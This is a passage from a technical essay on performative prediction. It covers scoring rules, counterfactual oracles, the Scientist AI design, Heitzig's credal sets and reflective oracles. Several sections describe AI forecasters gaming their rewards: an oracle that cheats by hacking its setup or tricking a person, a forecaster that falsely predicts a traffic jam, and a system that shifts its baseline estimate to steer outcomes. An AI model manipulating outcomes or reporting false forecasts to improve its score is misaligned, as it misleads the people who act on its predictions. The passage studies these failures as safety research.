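The bank has the opposite problem, since 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. A predictor that announces 90% instead of 10% raises the probability of a run by 80 percentage points, and auditors who only compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong. Rubi and Johannes point to prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person seem desirable and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, so either could affect whether anyone gets in touch.

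### What scoring rules reward

Developers could train a forecaster by scoring its predictions. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting its true belief gives a forecaster a better expected score than any other report, provided that the report does not affect the event. One such rule charges a penalty of $(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

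$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q).$$

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the first term. When $q = f(p)$, however, the forecast affects both, and a small error may be worth making if it leads to a more predictable event. For the bank, the formula gives these penalties:

| Announced | True probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
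|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

A forecaster gets the lowest penalty by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is inaccurate, and it makes a run more likely than any self-consistent prediction would.

Differentiating the expected penalty shows when the best-scoring forecast is accurate. Unless that forecast is 0 or 1, it satisfies

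$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The left side is the error. It is zero only if the forecast is 50% or if a slight change in the forecast would have no effect on the event. The error can therefore remain even when there is only one self-consistent prediction. Suppose that prediction is 60%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by a quarter of a point. The best-scoring forecast is then 65%, which makes the true probability 61.25%.

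Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem. For every such rule, there are cases where only one prediction is self-consistent but another scores better. If $f$ is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being self-consistent.

For events with two outcomes, the designer of the scoring rule can make the error as small as they like. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score for announcing $p$ when $p$ is accurate. The error of the best forecast between 0 and 1 is $f'(p)\,G'(p)/G''(p)$. If the designer chooses a rule with $G'(p) = e^{Kp}$, the error becomes $f'(p)/K$, which shrinks as $K$ grows.

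The stakes under the exponential rule vary enormously. It might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with similarly small errors has this defect. The exponential rule also favors one self-consistent prediction over the others. With a large $K$, it rewards a bank forecast near 90%, while the same rule with the two outcomes swapped rewards one near 10%. The person who picks the scoring rule therefore influences whether the bank survives.

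With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the forecast's error arbitrarily small. The unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence on the outcome.

In simulations with two outcomes and the squared-error rule, errors reached about 25 percentage points when each point added to the forecast raised the true probability by half a point. In 948 random cases with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the announced and true lists of probabilities averaged 0.10, which is about the error produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These are toy models, and they do not show how strongly real forecasts influence events.

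A training method can avoid rewarding the forecaster for its influence. In one method that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, the forecaster chooses its next prediction as if the probability that resulted from its last prediction were fixed. In the bank example, the forecaster ends up with an accurate forecast, but which one depends on where it starts. If it starts at 50%, it ends up at 10%, and if it starts at 70%, it ends up at 90%.

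Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the unpredictability term from the penalty. All three self-consistent bank forecasts would then have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer one over the others, though it would still have to choose. The estimate also requires at least two outcomes observed under the same conditions, but a bank may fail only once.

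#### Forecasting what follows from each response

Boeken and colleagues also suggest changing the question. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can say that infections will be few with distancing and many without it. Both statements stay correct whatever policymakers do after reading them. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it conditions on, which here is distancing.

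The bank's forecaster could likewise estimate the chance of failure if depositors withdraw a tenth of their money, and the chance if they withdraw half. If the announcement affects the bank only through withdrawals, the bank's finances determine both numbers, so a system that follows the grounded policy can give them. But a depositor still would not learn from these estimates how much the others will withdraw.

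A forecaster scored on conditional forecasts can improve its score by steering people away from options that are hard to predict. Suppose traffic on Route A is hard to predict and traffic on Route B is easy. If the forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam on Route A, every driver takes Route B, and the forecaster earns a good score for its Route B forecast. Nobody finds out that the Route A forecast was false. One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well the drivers' choice turns out for them.

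### Four oracle designs in one toy model

The researcher Stuart Armstrong built a toy model in which different oracles face the same performative question. An oracle announces a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome varies randomly around an average that depends on the announcement. Only −2 and 4 are self-consistent, meaning the average outcome equals the number announced. Outcomes vary much more after an announcement of 4 than after −2, and they don't vary at all after numbers below −2.5. Armstrong also let oracles cheat by announcing 2.5, which represents hacking the setup or tricking a person and gives a perfect score.

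| Design | Number it settles on | Average outcome after announcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 4 or −5 | 4 or −8 |
| Chooses among 11 whole numbers | −2 or −3 | −2 or −4 |
| Chooses among 101 values | 2.5 | 2.5, by cheating |
| Predicts as if nobody will read it | 1 | 2 |

The first oracle announces the average of all past outcomes. In 69% of 1,000 runs it settled on 4, where its average squared error was 16. In the other runs it fell to the lower limit of −5, because each low announcement produced an even lower outcome.

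The second oracle tries all its options and keeps the one with the smallest error. It chose −2 and −3 about equally often. Announcing −2 is right on average but subject to chance, while announcing −3 is always wrong by exactly 1, and the scoring rule rates the two equally. With more options, the third oracle found the cheat and kept using it.

The fourth learns only from the one turn in ten when the program hides its number and sends out 0 instead. The average outcome after 0 is 1, so it announces 1. It has no incentive to manipulate the outcome, because a hidden answer cannot influence anything. But when people read its answer, the average outcome is 2.

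### Answering as if nobody will read it

The fourth design is a counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe in detail. With some small probability, an erasure occurs. Nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down with zero reward before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

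$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o),$$

where $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer, $S$ is a proper scoring rule, and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the expected value of $F$ given an erasure. Since nobody reads an erased answer, this value does not depend on what the oracle says. The question therefore has a single correct answer, which facts other than the reply determine.

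A prediction of what would happen if nobody read it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. Suppose a company would earn 6 without a published forecast. The network predicts 6, people read this, and the company earns 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. During training, the error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

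This mismatch is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. In the Covid-19 example, the counterfactual oracle predicts many infections if policy makers would do nothing without a forecast. The policy makers read this and impose distancing, which prevents the infections, so the oracle's answer is useful even though the question has no self-consistent answer.

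Such an oracle is less useful to an investor who wants to know what a share will actually be worth next month, though the investor can adjust the figure if they know how others will react. It is also somewhat unclear what "nobody reads it" means when people expect a forecast. Depositors who know that the bank's forecast comes out every Friday might panic if it didn't appear, and the oracle would then be predicting the effects of the missing forecast.

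The design also depends on how people behave after an erasure. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict a world where they act on the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say nobody should ask again. Rubi and Johannes think users would want every answer and would rephrase the question until they got an answer.

They also describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other's. If the oracles keep adjusting to each other, they can settle only on self-consistent forecasts, so the original problem returns. An oracle could instead predict a world in which no oracles can exist, but that world might be too different from ours for the forecast to be useful, and nobody knows how to train an oracle to do this.

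According to *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an erasure just selects an answer for training. If the oracle cannot predict which answers will be selected, it has to treat the answers people read the same way as the ones used for training. But the post lists other safety problems and disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of the design as safe.

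### Separating the prediction from the announcement

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI, in which a Predictor estimates probabilities and a separate program called the Scaffold decides what to announce.

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating prior beliefs on a fixed body of data. The design treats an announcement as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$, meaning that the announcement is set from outside instead of observed. Seeing a well-informed forecaster announce 90% is evidence that the bank was already weak. If we set the announcement to 90% ourselves, it gives no evidence about the bank's past and can change only what happens next.

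The Predictor must be able to answer questions of the form "If the system announced 30%, how likely would a run be?" For the bank, its answers to all such questions form the curve $f$. Because each question fixes the announcement, the prior and the data determine a single answer, and the Predictor does not need to find a fixed point. Its training must not reward it for the effects of its announcements. Developers may add those effects to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

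The Scaffold then looks for an announcement $q$ that the Predictor would still endorse after taking its effects into account:

$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{announce } q)),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate. This is the condition for a self-consistent prediction, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true probability. If several values satisfy it, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which value leads to the lowest predicted probability of harm. If none does, it can announce a value that makes the residual, the gap between the two sides, about as small as possible. Before releasing any value, it also compares the predicted risk of harm with the risk of saying nothing, and it withholds the forecast if announcing it would add too much.

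If the designers have defined a bank run as the harm to avoid, the Scaffold picks 10% over 60% and 90%. A system trained on a scoring rule might also announce a low figure, but nobody could look up the reason.

The division of labor matters most when many predictions are self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. If the announced probability of moving up is between 25% and 75%, the counter moves up with exactly that probability. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor with a goal could push the counter toward a target number while staying accurate.

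They therefore call a Predictor consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when possible futures that the prior treats alike are swapped. In this example, exchanging up and down is such a swap. If the Predictor pushes the counter toward +10 on one side of zero, it must then push equally toward −10 on the other, so it cannot steer the counter toward +10 from everywhere. It could still steer the counter toward zero, because the swap leaves zero in place. The design requires the training process and the ideal posterior to be consequence-invariant, but a trained Predictor that makes errors may not be.

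#### What the Scaffold's designers still decide

What the Scaffold announces can depend on the definition of harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to the designers and call a very difficult question. Suppose the bank is insolvent and will lose more of its customers' money the longer it stays open. Given the same estimates from the Predictor, designers who want to prevent a run would have the Scaffold announce 10%, while designers who want to limit the eventual losses might have it announce 90%.

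The designers also decide how closely the announced and resulting probabilities must match. An exact match allows only a bank forecast of 60%, but if the Scaffold accepts a gap of up to one percentage point, it can choose any forecast from 56% to 64%. An audit can show which criterion the Scaffold applied, but not whether it was the right one. Heitzig would avoid the choice by reporting a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

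Withholding the forecast also has consequences. The design assumes that silence is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. A bank whose regular forecast suddenly stops may be one such case.

When no self-consistent prediction exists, minimizing the residual can give a poor answer. In the Covid-19 example, announcing 50% leads to no distancing, so infections are certain and the forecast is off by 50 points. Announcing 51% leads to distancing and no infections, so the forecast is off by 51 points. Minimizing the residual therefore means announcing 50% and letting people get infected. Minimizing harm would mean announcing 51%, but that number would still badly misinform anyone who took it as a forecast. The Predictor could instead tell the policy makers what to expect with and without distancing, and both forecasts would be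 correct.

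## Reporting the least self-consistent set of probabilities

Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold's designers decide which of several self-consistent forecasts it should announce. Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, wants to remove that choice because a capable system could exploit it. He does not object to the forecast's influence itself. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, called a credal set, instead of a single probability, and that a mathematical rule determine which set it reports.

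His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and a confident answer brings in more money and harder work. If the oracle announces 10%, 80% or 90%, that figure will be correct. But 80% is unstable, because if the oracle announces slightly more or less, the true chance ends up even further from 80%. If the oracle refuses to answer, her chance is 40%.

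Heitzig would not use a counterfactual oracle here, because the founder is going to read the answer.

### How people react to a set

Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success that the oracle expects if it reports the set $C$. The empty set stands for refusing to answer, so $f(\emptyset) = 0.4$. This number is the baseline. If $C$ contains a single number $p$, then $f(C)$ is a curve like the one for the bank. In Heitzig's invented formula, it is

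$$g(p) = p - \tfrac{25}{36}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.8)(p - 0.9)(3p + 1).$$

For larger sets, he supposes that the founder reacts to the range from the smallest number to the largest, and that ambiguity unsettles her and pulls the outcome toward 40%. If $m$ is the midpoint of the range and $w$ its width, then

$$f(C) = (1 - 0.6w)\,g(m) + 0.6w \times 0.4.$$

The two formulas give these results:

| The oracle reports | Her chance becomes |
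|---|---|
| nothing | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 10% to 40% | 22% |
| 30% to 90% | 49% |
| 10% to 90% | 41% |

Requiring $f(C)$ to be a member of $C$ ensures that the true probability is one of the numbers reported, but it also allows the useless answer "0% to 100%" to every question. It also brings back the choice between 10% and 90%, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both qualify, and neither contains a smaller set that does.

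The requirement also doesn't account for how people may respond to a set. "30% to 90%" qualifies because reporting it leads to a chance of 49%, which is within the range. But cautious investors might act as if the oracle had said 30%. Her chance would then be 22%, which is outside the range.

### The least self-consistent set

Heitzig therefore asks for a set that stays correct however people narrow it down. He calls a set $C$ strongly self-consistent if

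$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}.$$

The right-hand side is the set of reactions to every subset of $C$, including the empty one. So whichever part of the answer people act on, the resulting probability is in $C$, and every number in $C$ results from people acting on some part of the answer.

Now write $F(C)$ for the right-hand side. A strongly self-consistent set is a fixed point of $F$. If one set contains another, it also contains all of the other's subsets, so

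$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; F(A) \subseteq F(B).$$

This is monotonicity, the property that made Kripke's construction work. It holds here however people react, because $F$ is defined using all subsets. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that $F$ has a least fixed point, a strongly self-consistent set contained in all the others.

The proof uses all sets $C$ with $F(C) \subseteq C$. At least one exists, namely the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1. Let $M$ be the intersection of these sets.

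1. Each such $C$ contains $M$, so $F(M) \subseteq F(C) \subseteq C$. Since this is true of every such $C$, $F(M) \subseteq M$.
2. Applying $F$ to both sides gives $F(F(M)) \subseteq F(M)$, so $F(M)$ is itself one of the sets considered. It therefore contains $M$.
3. From 1 and 2, $F(M) = M$. Every other fixed point is also one of the sets considered, so it contains $M$.

This proof shows that a self-consistent set exists even when people react abruptly, whereas the graph argument for a single self-consistent number requires them to react smoothly.

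The empty set is a subset of every set, so every fixed point contains the baseline and the least set is never empty. If the answer has no effect on the event, $f$ always gives the same number, so the only fixed point is the set containing just that number, and the oracle gives an ordinary forecast.

Heitzig also considers reporting every probability that some answer could produce. This rule doesn't leave the AI any choice about what to report either, but it gives the founder a range of roughly 5% to 95%, from which she learns almost nothing.

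### The founder's answer

The least set can be built up from the empty set by applying $F$ repeatedly:

- Round 1 gives the baseline, 40%.
- Round 2 adds 31%, the reaction to an announcement of 40%.
- Round 3 adds 23%, the reaction to 31%, and 27%, the reaction to a report containing both 31% and 40%.

A set of $n$ numbers has $2^n$ subsets, so round 4 can contain up to 16 numbers. The new numbers fall toward 10% but never reach it in a finite number of rounds. Heitzig therefore requires the reported set to be closed, meaning it includes any number that its members get arbitrarily close to. If $f$ is continuous, adding those numbers after all the finite rounds completes the set. Otherwise the process may have to continue, as Kripke's does in an infinite language.

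Using a computer, Heitzig found that the founder's least set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus sparse isolated points up to 40%. It doesn't contain the optimistic values, 80% and 90%, because the baseline is below the 80% threshold and the reactions therefore drift down toward 10%.

He also defines a wider, "even-handed" variant, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the founder, this set is the interval from 10% to 90%.

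Both sets are self-consistent. She reacts only to the range, so reporting the least set has the same effect as reporting "10% to 40%" and gives her a 22% chance of success. Reporting the wider set gives her a 41% chance, and saying nothing would have given her 40%.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A set with scattered points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers a version in which the answer must be an interval. Whenever $F$ produces a set with gaps, this version fills them in. He proves that the least interval takes a simple form under two conditions:

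- The reaction $g(p)$ to a single number is continuous and never falls as $p$ rises.
- The reaction to a set always lies within the range of the reactions to its individual members.

Repeatedly applying $g$, starting from the baseline $a$, gives values that approach a self-consistent number $p^*$. The least interval has endpoints $a$ and $p^*$.

Suppose the founder reacts to single numbers as before and her reactions to sets meet the second condition. From a baseline of 40%, the interval grows to 31%–40%, then to 23%–40%, and in the limit to 10%–40%. Her original reactions to sets don't quite meet the condition. For instance, any single announcement between 98% and 100% gives her a chance of at least 94.5%, but announcing the range "98% to 100%" gives her 94.1%. The least interval is still 10%–40% with those reactions, because when any part of that interval is announced, the pull toward 40%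 doesn't move her chance outside it.

Filling the gaps weakens the guarantee, because the interval can then include probabilities that no reading of it would produce. No way of reading "10% to 40%" gives the founder a 35% chance, and she has a 40% chance only if she gets no answer. Her actual chance will still fall within the interval, whichever part of it people act on.

The interval does not always extend to the self-consistent number nearest the baseline. If the founder's baseline were 60%, the nearest stable value would be 90%, but the rule would report 10% to 60%. A report of "60% to 90%" would not be self-consistent, because investors who acted on 60% would lower her chance to 54%, which is outside that range.

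The construction also works for questions with more than two outcomes or questions about an average. The oracle reports a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Heitzig proves that a finite list of regions can approximate every convex answer as closely as the designers like. The approximation rounds outward, so it never makes the answer look more precise than it is, and the computation always ends.

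### A question that defeats every single number

Heitzig's rule also applies to self-defeating questions, though he does not work through one. Suppose that in the Covid-19 example, where no single number is self-consistent, policy makers now also impose distancing at exactly 50%.

If the oracle refuses to answer, the policy makers do nothing and the infections are certain, so the baseline is 100%. The least interval must contain this baseline and the reaction to an announcement of 100%, which is 0%. The only interval that contains both is $[0, 1]$, so the oracle reports "0% to 100%".

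The interval is $[0, 1]$ whatever the baseline. If the baseline is below 50%, announcing it makes the infections certain, so the interval must contain 100%, and therefore also 0%, because announcing 100% makes them impossible. If the baseline is 50% or more, announcing it makes the infections impossible, so the interval must contain 0%, and therefore also 100%, because announcing 0% makes them certain. The policy makers' reaction to a range doesn't matter either, since $[0, 1]$ already contains every probability that could result.

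Reporting "0% to 100%" corresponds to saying that the question has no grounded answer. That range is correct but rules out nothing, so separate forecasts with and without distancing would be more useful.

If the answer doesn't have to be an interval, the least set can contain just 0% and 100%. This happens if the policy makers respond to the report "either 0% or 100%" by definitely imposing distancing or definitely not imposing it. They learn from this report that the outcome will not be a matter of chance.

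### Why "least" means something different here

Kripke and Heitzig both use a least fixed point, but they order the possible answers in opposite ways. Kripke starts with every sentence unknown and adds truth values, so his least fixed point gives truth values to as few sentences as possible. Heitzig starts with the empty set and adds probabilities each round. A larger set rules out fewer possibilities, so his least fixed point is the most specific self-consistent set. The set from 0% to 100%, which corresponds to "unknown", is at the top of his ordering.

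Heitzig calls the least set the "least-committal" answer. But in the usual sense of a credal set, "10% to 40%" commits the oracle to more than "10% to 90%" does, because it excludes probabilities above 40%.

The difference matters most for questions like the truth-teller. Suppose the probability of an event is 40% if the oracle gives no answer, and people believe any probability the oracle announces and thereby make it correct. Every probability is then self-consistent, but the least set contains only 40%, because 40% is the reaction both to no answer and to an answer of 40%. Heitzig's least fixed point therefore gives one exact number, while Kripke's gives the truth-teller no value.

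These are the interval answers when the baseline is 40%:

| Effect of announcing $p$ | Similar sentence | Least interval | Even-handed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "It rained in Oslo yesterday" | 40% | 40% |
| The chance becomes $p$ | Truth-teller | 40% | 0% to 100% |
| Below 50% makes the event certain, otherwise impossible | Liar | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The answer of 40% to the truth-teller question does not satisfy the grounded policy, which requires that something other than the answer determine which answer is correct. An answer of 70% would have been just as accurate. The baseline, meaning what would have happened without an answer, determines only which correct answer the oracle gives. The even-handed variant is closer to Kripke on this question, though one can still defend 40% because a fact other than the answer selects it and announcing it does not change the event's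 probability from the baseline.

A direct counterpart of Kripke's procedure would run in the other direction, starting with the interval from 0% to 100%, which rules out nothing, and applying the same rule until the interval stops shrinking. The founder's interval shrinks to about 5%–95%, then 8%–93%, and in the limit to 10%–90%. This process reaches the greatest fixed point instead of the least. It never rules out anything for the truth-teller or the liar.

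Starting from the top also makes it safe to stop early, as with Kripke's procedure. At every stage, the interval contains the reactions to all its parts, so more rounds could only make the answer more precise. Heitzig's procedure starts from the empty set, so it has to finish before the oracle can use its result. If the oracle stops after two rounds, it reports 31% to 40%, and investors who act on 31% lower the founder's chance to 23%, which is outside the range.

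Rounding outward to whole percentages ensures that the procedure ends. Each new round must widen the interval by at least one percentage point, so at most 100 rounds can follow the first.

### What is left to choose

Heitzig writes that his least set "carries no agency" and has no parameters beyond the type of set allowed. This is true once the designers have specified all of the rule's inputs, because the rule then gives only one answer and the oracle cannot choose another. The rule also treats the two outcomes alike, unlike the exponential scoring rule. If the founder asks about failure instead of success, the interval from 10% to 40% becomes 60% to 90%.

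But the choice of inputs matters. The type of set determines whether the policy makers hear "0% to 100%" or "either 0% or 100%". The designers must also choose between the least set and the even-handed one, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. In the founder's case, that choice determines whether the chance of success is 22% or 41%. Heitzig argues that both rules are free of agency because the designers fix them in advance. The oracle then doesn't make the choice, but someone still does, as with the Scaffold.

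#### The baseline

The baseline can matter even more. In the bank example, the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. If depositors' reactions to ranges meet the second condition of the interval theorem, the least interval depends on the chance of a run without a forecast as follows:

| Chance of a run without a forecast | Least interval |
|---|---|
| 30% | 10% to 30% |
| 59% | 10% to 59% |
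| 60% | 60% |
| 61% | 61% to 90% |

A difference of two percentage points in the baseline changes the answer from "at most 59%" to "at least 61%". If people act on what they read, that change could decide whether the bank survives. Heitzig thinks it is right to leave out the equilibria on the other side of the threshold, because someone who started from the baseline and kept updating would not reach them. But depositors read a single published answer, so an oracle that announced 90% could make 90% correct even with a baseline of 30%.

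The baseline is also hard to measure. The least set is never empty, so an oracle that always follows the rule never refuses to answer, and nobody observes what happens after a refusal. The designers could withhold some answers at random, but people who expect a forecast may react to its absence, as with the bank's missing Friday forecast. The designers would also have to decide whether the baseline means an explicit refusal or a world in which nobody asked.

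#### The estimate of how people react

The same problem affects all of $f$. There are 5,151 intervals with whole-percentage endpoints, counting single numbers. The oracle may need to estimate the reaction to any of them, but it reports only one, and the outcome is evidence about that one alone. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Structural assumptions such as the conditions of the interval theorem reduce the number of reactions to estimate, but these assumptions need justification.

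Errors in these estimates may be hard to notice. Suppose the bank's true baseline is 59% and the oracle estimates 61%. The oracle reports "61% to 90%", and depositors who act on any part of that range produce a probability within it. The answer looks correct, although the true baseline would have led to a different answer. A system that preferred one outcome could exploit this by shifting its baseline estimate, even though the rule for choosing the set leaves it no choice.

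Heitzig's training proposal reduces that incentive. One network predicts the probability of the event for each hypothetical report, and a separate search uses those predictions to find the least set. Developers score the network only on its prediction for the report that the oracle actually made, and they block training signals from passing through the search. Training therefore does not reward the network for steering the search toward a more predictable outcome. The proposal also avoids scoring sets directly, which would require a proper scoring rule for set-valued forecasts, and such rules are hard to design. But the training does not guarantee accurate predictions for reports that the oracle never makes.

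This division closely matches the one between the Predictor and the Scaffold in Scientist AI, and Heitzig presents his rule as a way for the Scaffold to break ties. The match is imperfect because the Scaffold releases one output, while the rule produces a set.

A set may be more useful inside the system, where software can act on its upper end. Suppose a safety check blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. A single number chosen from an estimate of "0.2% to 3%" might fall on either side of that limit. Heitzig suggests using the upper probability to decide whether to go ahead, hold back or pass the decision to someone else. That helps only if the set is wide enough to include the harmful outcomes. The least set can leave out a self-consistent outcome that is on the other side of a threshold from the baseline, so the even-handed variant seems safer for this purpose.

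Heitzig reports no test of his proposal with real people, and there appears to be no published reply to it. Researchers could give participants a single probability, a range or no forecast, ask them to make an investment, and compare their choices. This would test the interval theorem's assumption that people react to a range roughly as they react to the numbers in it.

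## Answering at random or with a probability

For a self-defeating question, Heitzig's proposed rule gives "0% to 100%", which helps the user no more than declining to answer. Other researchers have looked for ways to answer every question, such as having the system reply yes or no partly at random, or report a single probability even for a paradoxical sentence.

### Reflective oracles

One program can predict another by running it, but if the second program also runs the first, neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes how such programs can consult a reflective oracle instead.

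A query consists of a program $M$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program may flip coins and may consult the same oracle, even about itself. If $M$ always stops with output 0 or 1, the oracle must obey two conditions:

- If $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle always answers yes.
- If $M$ outputs 1 with probability less than $p$, the oracle always answers no.

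If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Each call gets a fresh answer, independent of all earlier ones.

Let $M$ be a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. $M$ queries the oracle on whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $x$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - x$.

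1. Suppose $1 - x > 1/2$. The oracle must then always answer yes, so $x = 1$ and $M$ never outputs 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose $1 - x < 1/2$. The oracle must then always answer no, so $x = 0$ and $M$ always outputs 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. The only remaining case is $1 - x = 1/2$. The oracle answers by a fair coin, and $M$ outputs 1 half the time.

If $M$ asks about 80% instead, the same argument shows that the oracle answers yes 20% of the time and $M$ outputs 1 with probability 80%.

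The policy makers in the Covid-19 example could take the role of $M$. Suppose they ask a reflective oracle whether the chance of many infections is above 50%, and they impose distancing only if it answers yes. The oracle then answers yes half the time, and the infections occur half the time. This is consistent. An oracle that always answered yes would instead prevent every outbreak, but it would always be wrong.

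Randomness works here because a query to a reflective oracle is about a probability, whereas "Will you answer no to this question?" is about one particular reply, so randomness does not resolve it. When the probability is exactly 1/2, either answer satisfies the conditions. Someone who asks the oracle about $M$ gets a different coin flip from the one $M$ acts on, so the answer does not reveal what $M$ will do next.

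### Why a choice remains

The proof that a reflective oracle exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The Covid-19 graph illustrates the idea. The true probability of infections is 1 for forecasts up to 50% and 0 for higher ones, so the curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it. If any probability between 0 and 1 is allowed at exactly 50%, a vertical line fills the jump and crosses the diagonal.

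Kakutani's theorem covers rules like this one, which may allow a range of results. The rule takes an infinite table listing the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query and the probability that each program outputs 1. It returns the set of all tables that would be correct responses to that table. Where a program's probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer yes with any probability. The theorem requires that each set is nonempty and contains every weighted average of its members. It also requires that if a sequence of tables and a sequence of correct responses to them both converge, the limit of the responses is a correct response to the limit of the tables. Under these conditions, some table is a correct response to itself, and that table describes a reflective oracle.

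The theorem doesn't establish how many such tables there are. Let $N$, the counterpart of the truth-teller, be a program that asks the oracle whether $N$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs what the oracle predicts. The oracle satisfies the conditions if it always answers yes, always answers no, or flips a fair coin.

The same freedom appears when programs interact. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that programs which use a reflective oracle to choose their best action always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game results from some reflective oracle. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Which equilibrium they play depends on the oracle. One oracle makes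 both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each flip a coin, so they often block each other.

The oracle has even more freedom with programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 20%, outputs 0 with probability 30% and otherwise never stops, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as anything from 20% to 70%. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), any probability distribution over sequences becomes computable with the help of some reflective oracle. An oracle's arbitrary answers can therefore contain any information, including information someone put there on purpose.

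### Agents that predict themselves

Most research on reflective oracles concerns agents that must predict one another. In one problem from game theory, each player holds beliefs about the others' strategies and chooses the best response, but that response must itself be a strategy the others consider possible. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve this problem by constructing a class of strategies with this property. In a known game repeated forever, the players eventually play almost as they would at a Nash equilibrium.

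An agent can also be uncertain about its own future moves and predict them the way it predicts other agents' moves. Wyeth and colleagues show that with a reflective oracle, such an agent's actual strategy is among those it considers possible. They find it hard to justify assuming that all players consult the same oracle, but think the assumption is more sensible when a single agent predicts itself.

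*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* centers on agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world. If such an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can treat its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The paper also introduces a related oracle that answers questions about only one predictor and does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never stop. It is unclear whether even this narrower oracle is unique.

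The newest application is learning from partial rules. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a sequence of zeros and ones in which every second digit repeats the one before it and the other digits follow no computable pattern. Solomonoff induction, the standard ideal predictor, can fail to learn the repetition. Kusum's predictor succeeds because a reflective oracle allows its hypotheses to refer to its own forecasts. These hypotheses include one in which every second digit repeats and the predictor's own forecasts are right about the rest.

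### A probability in place of truth

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed replacing the truth predicate with a probability. They worked on the idea at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, hoping to get around the limit that Löb's theorem sets on a system's trust in its own proofs. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) gives their objections to truth-value gaps. A language with gaps cannot test whether a sentence is undefined, and once self-reference is involved, many ordinary properties of interest become undefined along with the paradoxes. Most meaningful claims need a probability anyway, so they thought little would be lost by giving one to the liar sentence too.

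Their language contains a symbol $P$ for the probabilities that the system itself assigns. The system must know these probabilities almost exactly:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{``}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{''}) = 1.$$

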